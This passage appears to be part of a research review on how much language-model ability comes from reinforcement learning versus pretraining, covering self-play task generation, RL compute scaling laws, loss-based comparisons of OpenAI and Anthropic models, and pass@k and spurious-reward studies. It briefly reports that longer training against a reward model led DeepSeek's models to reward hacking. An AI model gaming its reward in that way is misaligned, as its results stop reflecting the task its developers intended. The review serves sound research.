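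*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) extends the same arrangement to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. A language model invents each problem and writes it in words, in mathematics and in code that an existing solver program can run. The same model then gets only the words and has to reconstruct the mathematics and the code. The method needs no human annotators and no stronger model as a teacher.

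Other researchers have changed which tasks the model learns from. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the task-setting model's reward on how a task changes the solver rather than on difficulty alone, and uses Python or Lean to check the solutions. The task-setting model still starts from past tasks or an existing theorem. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a setup where Python computes the correct answer to each proposed problem and a separate filter selects which problems enter training.

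*Explorer-Zero* (October 2026) deals with longer tasks. It uses two agents that start from the same base model. The first explores an environment and marks subtasks as it goes, and the system records the state of the environment at each mark. The second then attempts the whole task, with a reward that takes the subtasks into account, so it should have something to learn from even when it fails partway.

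These systems show that a model can write practice tasks in place of people when a program can check the results. It is less clear who should write the tasks for work that no program can check.

### DiscoRL

In every system described so far, people designed the rule that turns experience into changes in the network, such as the GRPO formula. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes a system that found such a rule by machine. Many agents learned in many environments using a shared rule, itself a neural network. The system then adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward, and repeated the process.

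The rule it found, DiscoRL, beat the existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an independent summary, it also worked on games not used in its development, and a second version became stronger after training on more varied environments. Oh and colleagues found that the rule made agents predict useful things the researchers had not specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

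DiscoRL goes a step beyond *The Bitter Lesson*, because even part of its learning method came from experience. It needed no human text, but people supplied the games and their scores, and it learned how to learn in such games. It contains no knowledge of medicine or law that could replace what a language model gets from its corpus.

### Do closed worlds tell us about open ones?

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a machine can surpass human knowledge without starting from it. But the conditions that made this possible are rare outside games. Silver and Sutton's imagined health assistant can't try 1,600 versions of a user's next month and pick the best. It also can't collect 29 million complete episodes in 40 days, because people's bodies take weeks to respond. And a good life has no agreed score, unlike a game of Go.

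Developers also used more human text as the tasks became less like a board game, which favours the other side of the argument. The board-game programs used none, AlphaProof used 300 billion tokens, and R1-Zero, which worked on the widest range of subjects of the three, used 14.8 trillion. This doesn't prove that they needed the text. Text is cheap and it works, so a developer has little reason to leave it out.

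Silver could reasonably reply that the same was true of Go in 2016. DeepMind first used human games because they were available, and only later found that the program played better without them. On this view, today's language models are at the stage of AlphaGo, and no one has yet built their equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The comparison is weakest at the start of training. Random moves in Go always produce a winner, but random characters almost never produce a working program, a proof of anything interesting or a useful reply to a patient. An agent that starts without human data in an open world would need some other source of early feedback, and the Go results don't show what that could be.

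Even with a pretrained model, RL has been harder to extend to tasks whose results can't be checked reliably. DeepSeek used a reward model to train R1 on general requests, but only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. Guo and colleagues found that training with it for more steps could lead to reward hacking. They expect RL to surpass people on any task that a program can evaluate, but regard tasks without a dependable reward, such as writing, as an open challenge. The evidence therefore supports Silver and Sutton's weaker claim, that experience can take a system far beyond the text it started with, much better than it supports starting with no text at all.

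### What "zero" means in each name

The word "zero" means something different in almost every case. For AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, it means no human games; for R1-Zero, no worked examples between pretraining and RL; and for Absolute Zero, no outside collection of tasks and answers. Each name refers to an input that earlier systems had needed, not to the inputs that remained. The difference matters for data filtering because R1-Zero and Absolute Zero both had a corpus that developers could have filtered, while AlphaGo Zero had none. The table lists what people supplied to each system.

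| System | Human text | Human demonstrations | Tasks | Rules or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | None | Millions of expert moves | The game of Go | Rules and scoring, plus handcrafted features |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | None | The game of Go | Rules, scoring and board symmetries |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | None | Chess, shogi and Go | Rules and scoring of each game |
| AlphaProof (2025) | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | About 300,000 proof steps | About 1 million human problems, which a model turned into 80 million formal ones | Lean |
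| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 14.8 trillion tokens, through its base model | None after pretraining | Questions with known answers or tests | Rules that check the answer and its format |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | The corpus of its Qwen or Llama starting model | None during self-play | Written by the model, within three types that people designed | Python |
| DiscoRL (2025) | None | None | Atari games and other environments | The games' own rules and scores |
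| Explorer-Zero (2026) | The corpus of its base model | None during self-play | Written by the model | An environment whose states the system can record |

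## How much of frontier models' ability now comes from reinforcement learning?

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, go through pretraining before RL, as did every language model described so far, so the question is how much RL adds. Developers have disclosed a few figures about how much compute they use for RL. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published how well their base models predict text, which lets outsiders find models that predict about equally well but differ in ability. On this evidence, RL and the changes that came with it account for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again.

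### RL's share of compute

The most precise compute figure is for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. That relatively small amount of compute raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

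Other disclosures compare RL compute between models but don't give RL's share of training compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two early *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would raise that to 10%, but if it used 10%, RL would match pretraining.

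A SemiAnalysis estimate for late 2026, cited by Lambert, puts post-training at 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute and pretraining at 7%. That is about eight times as much for post-training as for pretraining, whereas R1-Zero's RL used less than a twenty-fifth as much compute as its pretraining. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's covers one RL run and SemiAnalysis's covers all post-training at two companies. How much RL went into any particular frontier model of 2026 remains unknown.

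### What more RL compute buys

In pretraining, developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict fairly well from small experiments how a much larger run will turn out. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar law for RL. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them.

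The results followed an S-shaped curve:

success rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

The ceiling is the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL, the midpoint is the compute at which it has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2, which is close to the value in one of their experiments. It solves 40% of the problems at the midpoint. Doubling the compute raises that to 52%, a second doubling to about 58%, and a third to about 59%.

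Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other popular adjustments only changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, and some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones.

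The starting model also mattered a great deal. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute and had a far higher ceiling. These ceilings apply to one model trained on a fixed set of problems, so they don't show that RL will soon stop improving models. A developer can write harder problems or start again from a better base model.

Most training runs stop long before the curve flattens. In that range, a simpler rule works about as well: every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the success rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests both rules on RL runs and finds that they fit the results closely. In mathematics, their forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute, which is a short range compared with the tenfold increases developers have made from one model to the next. The forecasts are less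 reliable in coding and planning, which are central to the agents Silver and Sutton predict.

Steady gains also become expensive when each one takes ten times as much compute. On OpenAI's graphs for o1, accuracy on the AIME rose about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. At half the slope, the same gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much RL compute. The comparison slightly overstates RL's relative cost, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer.

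The first increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started so small. If a developer begins with RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as DeepSeek did, multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total by about a third. Multiplying by ten again more than triples the total. The rapid growth of RL in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that gains from RL will continue at the same pace, unless total compute grows much faster or RL becomes more efficient.

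### How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. Testing many ways to split the budget on large language models would cost too much, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used small models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters and chess, where a program could check every move exactly.

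They followed the usual order of training. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then trained on examples that explored several possible continuations before choosing one, all written in chess moves instead of words. Finally, the researchers applied GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and summarised the results in a joint law:

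success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

The first term is the success rate after a reference amount of RL, and it is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. In the second term, g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain is larger for models that saw more tokens in pretraining and, to a lesser extent, for models with more parameters. Better pretraining therefore raises the success rate at a given amount of RL and makes further RL more productive.

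For example, suppose that after a reference amount of RL, a weak base model solves 30% of puzzles and gains 6 percentage points from each tenfold increase, while a strong one solves 40% and gains 10. With ten times as much RL, they reach 36% and 50%. The strong model with more RL therefore scores 20 points higher than the weak model with the reference amount. Better pretraining alone would have added 10 points, and more RL alone would have added 6. The other 4 appear only when both improve, so there is no fair way to credit them to either. If frontier models behave similarly, the share of their ability that comes from RL has no exact value, even for someone who knows every detail of their training.

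Shen and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss almost always performed better after a lot of RL. The rank correlation between loss and performance had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that loss predicted the ranking perfectly. The correlation between the number of pretraining tokens and the speed of improvement was weaker, at 0.84.

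They then used the law to find the best split between pretraining and RL for untested budgets. RL's best share rose from about 20% of compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. With a small budget, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL does little for a weak model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller improvements and RL becomes a better use of compute. This applies to success on the first attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained little from RL.

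Developers have also shifted compute towards RL as their budgets have grown, in line with these results. The percentages are a poor guide to a frontier laboratory's budget, because the models were tiny and chess is much narrower than writing software or answering questions. Shen and colleagues found the same general pattern in mathematics when they applied RL to 14 pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. This supports the chess results, though it covers only one size of model.

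Shen and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's essay as a case for learning from experience, but they consider learning from it alone "not yet practical" for language models, because a model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward. They conclude that the question for now is how good the pretrained model needs to be.

### Why a large compute share can carry little information

Suppose a model generates a trillion tokens during RL, in 100 million episodes of 10,000 tokens each. If the only feedback is whether each attempt was right or wrong, each episode provides at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 12.5 megabytes.

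*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts the upper limit on what a model can learn from pretraining text at about 16 bits per token, because the model chooses among roughly 100,000 possible tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens of text could carry 160,000 times as much information as the verdicts. This exaggerates the difference, since a trained model can already predict much of what comes next. A model with an average loss of 0.9 has about 1.3 bits left to learn from each token, which still gives the text about 13,000 times as much information. Some of those bits are accidents of wording that no model could predict.

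Many verdicts also provide less than one bit of information. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, each result provides about 0.47 bits on average, and if it succeeds once in a hundred, about 0.08. A task it always or never solves provides none. These figures quantify the doubt that Patel relayed from Toby Ord. A company can spend most of its compute on RL while the model still gets most of its information from text.

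But the amount of information a model receives doesn't determine how much its behaviour improves. AlphaGo Zero's longest run produced 29 million games, so at one bit per game, the final results contained less than four megabytes. The program still became far stronger than any human, because it used computation to work out the consequences of the rules. A language model might similarly improve a lot from a few verdicts if pretraining has already taught it several ways to approach a problem. It takes only 27 bits to pick out one option from more than 100 million. RL could greatly change what the model does without adding much knowledge.

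The count also leaves out what an agent observes during an episode. An agent working on software reads error messages and documentation, which can contain much more information than the final pass or fail result. GRPO doesn't train the model to predict these observations, but they affect what it writes next. Suppose an agent reads in a manual that a command needs an unusual setting, uses that setting and passes the test. The update makes the model more likely to use the setting again, and it may later do so without consulting the manual. A single episode can therefore add more than one bit of information about the world to the model's parameters. Rewards can also be more detailed than pass or fail, and a grade with 16 levels can carry up to four bits.

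The one-bit limit is therefore good evidence that compute share is a poor measure of influence, but it doesn't show how much ability RL adds. Comparing models whose pretraining was about equally good is a better way to measure that.

### Models with similar loss but different ability

Pretraining loss makes such comparisons possible because it does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers measure it on the base model, before RL. When a later model has about the same loss as an earlier one but is much more capable, something other than predicting text better must explain most of the difference.

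OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures are given as *log-perplexity*, another name for the average loss per token. Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to compare their progress and help set shared safety limits. He sees most AI methods as ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large corpus.

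According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small changes in loss can evidently go with large changes in ability, though these models differed in other ways too.

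Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of OpenAI's perplexity figures, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss. The analysis concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

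Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own curve. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). The largest increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but also a higher index score, so a developer could make a more capable model from a base that was worse at predicting text.

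These comparisons support giving post-training a large share of the credit, but post-training includes more than RL. Reasoning models also use much more inference compute, because they write thousands of extra tokens before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes heavier use of RL, greater inference compute and written-out reasoning as overlapping changes that arrived within the same few months. The effects of RL and inference compute are hard to separate even in principle, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, and the model couldn't use that skill without the extra tokens.

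Epoch AI found that progress sped up around that time on three of its four measures. It found no speedup on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has five attempts to solve by writing code, without outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on that kind of work, so one explanation is that RL mainly improved the skills developers trained for. If so, RL's contribution looks larger on popular benchmarks than it would on tasks chosen at random.

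The timing of faster progress at different companies also points to RL. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up by a similar factor until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up RL later than OpenAI did, while some observers attribute the acceleration to coding agents that speed up Anthropic's research. The data are sparse. Anthropic's first reasoning model also came out well before its scores accelerated, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires that the large increase in RL came after that model.

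Ivanov makes a more direct estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can measure their base models' loss (how badly they predict text). Among models whose base models had the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of pretraining data.

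The estimate implies that about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped improving at prediction. That half covers every advance outside pretraining, including training on answers written by stronger models, so RL's own contribution may be smaller. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude. It is still the best single figure available, and it suggests that RL accounts for a substantial part of the progress, but not nearly all of it.

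### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Pretraining at OpenAI improved sharply in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the change for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

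The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would take more than three years at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months after ChatGPT. The first line averages that quick improvement with the long flat period that followed. So the 2026 rate is unusually fast compared with 2023 to 2025, but not compared with the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

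One reading is that AI progress is speeding up, perhaps because AI now does more of the research. Another is that OpenAI had fixed a problem with its pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied the improvements it had saved up, then used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

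gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat. That seems right, because it accounts for both the flat period and the sudden fall without assuming any change in how fast people discover new methods. The two readings lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once the company has used its saved-up research. If AI is accelerating the research, the fall should continue or get steeper, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects that a comparable wave of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

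The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI tests its models on its own codebase, which is private, so copies are unlikely to have entered the training data by accident. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with that model's developers, one of them calls this codebase "a very good held out" dataset. But it contains only one company's code, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A model could become much better at predicting this code without improving equally at history or medicine. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the newsletter expresses doubt about this.

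OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which may also distort the figures. Suppose a model's total loss on a piece of code is 90. If the code is split into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If a new method splits the same code into 90 longer tokens, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the prediction is equally good. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the figures may understate how much pretraining improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, in which case post-training would account for somewhat less of the progress in those years.

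Anthropic uses different test data, so its losses can't be compared directly with the other company's. Only changes within each company's curve are informative, and even those are hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If that minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 would remove half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only a quarter.

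### Is learning from human data slowing down?

When Silver and Sutton published their essay in April 2025, it was reasonable to think that progress from human data was slowing. Outsiders could see that the largest recent gains had come from reasoning models, and OpenAI's figures now show that its base models had barely improved at prediction since GPT-4, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The figures for 2026 show that this slowdown was not due to a limit on what pretraining could do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls arguing in 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing and was merely "boring" compared with RL, and OpenAI's recent models are evidence for his view.

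The lower loss doesn't show that the models are learning from more human text, because loss also falls when a developer trains a larger model on the same corpus or finds a more efficient training method. Developers can also add synthetic data or include more code, and more code would help particularly on a test made of code. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the test set, newer models trained on similar code might predict it better without having learned more from people. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Outsiders could tell how much of the improvement came from human writing only if OpenAI also disclosed what was in each corpus.

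The 2026 results therefore weaken one argument for the shift to experience, but they don't prove the opposite. Useful human text could be running short, as Silver and Sutton say, while pretraining continues to improve for other reasons. The results also don't show that future progress depends on better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan worries that limits on pretraining loss would push developers towards RL. The chess results suggest that improving RL alone would be slower than improving both together, since RL adds less to a weaker base model, but they don't show how far RL alone could go.

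Data filtering depends more on whether developers could inspect the text before training than on who wrote it. Developers can search and filter synthetic documents as well as human ones, so with the improvements in pretraining, a large part of what models learn still comes from text they can filter. The gains from RL between 2023 and 2025 came after pretraining. Whether filtering the corpus could have limited those gains depends on whether RL taught the models something new or made better use of what they had already learned in pretraining.

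## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or draw out what text already taught?

The answer determines whether the pretraining corpus limits what a model can ever do or is only a starting point whose influence could fade as RL continues. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly by comparing models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. Most of their results, though seemingly contradictory, fit a middle position in which RL can combine and extend skills that pretraining supplied but usually makes no progress when those skills are missing.

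### What many attempts reveal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over a set of problems. The table shows how it changes with p for 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used per question in training R1-Zero, and for 1,024, which is feasible when testing a model.

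| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

A solution with a probability of 1 in 100 appears in about 15% of groups, often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, while one with a probability of 1 in a million appears in about one of every 62,500 groups. If every question in R1-Zero's training had been that hard, its 5.3 million attempts would have included about five successes.

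RL can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. But the probability of each response changes during training, and practice on easier problems can make a rare solution to a harder problem more common.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any solution even before RL. The practical dispute is whether RL lets a model find solutions that it would not otherwise have found in any realistic number of attempts. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

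### Base models that catch up

A model can get better at solving problems on the first attempt while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. If a base model solves each of 100 problems one time in ten, its expected success rate is 10% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 99.9% with 64 attempts (pass@64). If, after RL, it solves 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, both figures are 60%.

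Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

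In *What Broke & Why*, Verma found the same crossover in a newer model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The RL-trained version was about 4.8 points ahead of the original at 4 to 16 attempts, but behind it at 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at both small and large k. The test can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, and in this comparison new text did so while RL did not.

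These training runs may have been too short for new abilities to appear. In ProRL (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, including on some tasks where the starting model failed. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, and they periodically reset that copy so that the model could keep changing. They argued that prolonged RL let the model solve problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts.

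*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four researchers worked on both studies. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would produce some changes in each direction, but not normally such an imbalance.

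On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the base model and the ProRL model both reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, an earlier ProRL model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore extended what the model could solve, but only in a few areas and with losses in others.

ProRL's starting model had already trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. The starting model had therefore learned from text some of what RL teaches, which left less for its own RL to add. This makes the results better evidence about further RL on a reasoning model than about RL on a base model.

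### Rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a different kind of evidence that RL can draw out existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 points when they rewarded attempts at random. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for that improvement.

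Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During RL, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. If nothing else had changed, a rise to 90% would have increased accuracy from about 49% to 58%, which is less than half of the gain from random rewards.

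A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's cap on each update. A cap of 20% doesn't restrict a token whose probability is already 0.90, because it can't rise by that much, but a token at 0.02 gets no credit for rising above 0.024. Over many random updates, this can favour whatever the model was already likely to do.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards in RL, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had memorised the test. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, hypothesising that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The other is that stronger models from any family can improve this way. One group found gains outside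 Qwen and judged the effect of the cap too small to matter.

The dispute is unresolved, but it doesn't undermine RL with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models were trained. On a benchmark without memorised problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. These results are a reason to distrust evidence from Qwen models on old benchmarks, whichever side it supports.

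### Combining known skills

Researchers can avoid memorised tests by inventing tasks that no corpus contains. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up 25 operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names. For example, if func_15 reverses a string and func_16 repeats its last letter, then func_16(func_15("abc")) is "cbaa". They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each operation separately, then trained it with RL on problems that combined two operations.

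The model's accuracy on operations it had not practised combining rose from 5% to about 30% for problems with three operations, and from 1% to 15% for problems with four. RL on single operations barely helped with combinations. The skill of combining also transferred to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, but only if the model had already learned the game's basic steps.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to predict them as text. Trained this way on the same two-operation problems, the model never scored above 2.6% on three-operation problems. This is probably because the model learns nothing from failed attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and six failures. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the shortcut along with the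 rest of the successful attempt. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it is more common among the failures.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used this contrast between successes and failures to explain what they saw in a small model they had pretrained. The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In RL, it had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and got a reward of 1 if that letter was right.

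Each attempt could use only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it often solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several steps into one, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". The researchers could check every replacement against the known rules, which let them separate valid shortcuts from lucky mistakes.

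The order in which the model learned may explain some of the disagreement between studies. For about the first 5,000 steps, it mainly became more reliable at using single rules. It then began to use valid shortcuts more often, and by around 12,500 steps it used them more than single rules. If the researchers had stopped early, they would have concluded that RL only drew out existing skills. Step counts in a tiny model don't translate directly to a large one, but many experiments that found no new abilities ran for 1,000 steps or fewer.

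The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Before RL, it rarely solved problems that were too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 with 16 attempts at each. In 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers tested this, it also correctly used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required.

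This is the best evidence so far that RL can build procedures a model did not have in usable form, though the new ability is narrow. The starting models already knew each step but lacked room to write them all out, so RL taught them a shorter way to reach answers they might have found with more tokens.

### When combining fails

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They invented an arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols and taught versions of the model to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or both. They then trained these versions with RL on longer problems. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). The model that knew both passed 95%, mainly because it learned to choose the right method for each problem,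 and no new method appeared.

They also tested problems made of linked parts. When the earlier examples included problems with two linked parts, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five. RL produced no improvement when the examples had no linked parts, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

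The results may conflict because the first RL tasks differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with combinations of two operations, the smallest possible, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with combinations of at least three parts and used a smaller model. If that model almost never succeeded, GRPO had almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

The choice of training problems also matters, because a model doesn't reliably learn to combine skills unless the reward depends on combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. These results agree with what Yuan and colleagues found when they trained only on single operations.

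Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, which it had not trained on, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Some of this improvement may come from making fewer slips in longer calculations rather than from learning new mathematics.

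### How much pretraining has to supply

Researchers have to control both pretraining and RL to find out what RL needs from pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. A problem might give the number of elephants in one zoo and describe how the numbers of other animals depend on it. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

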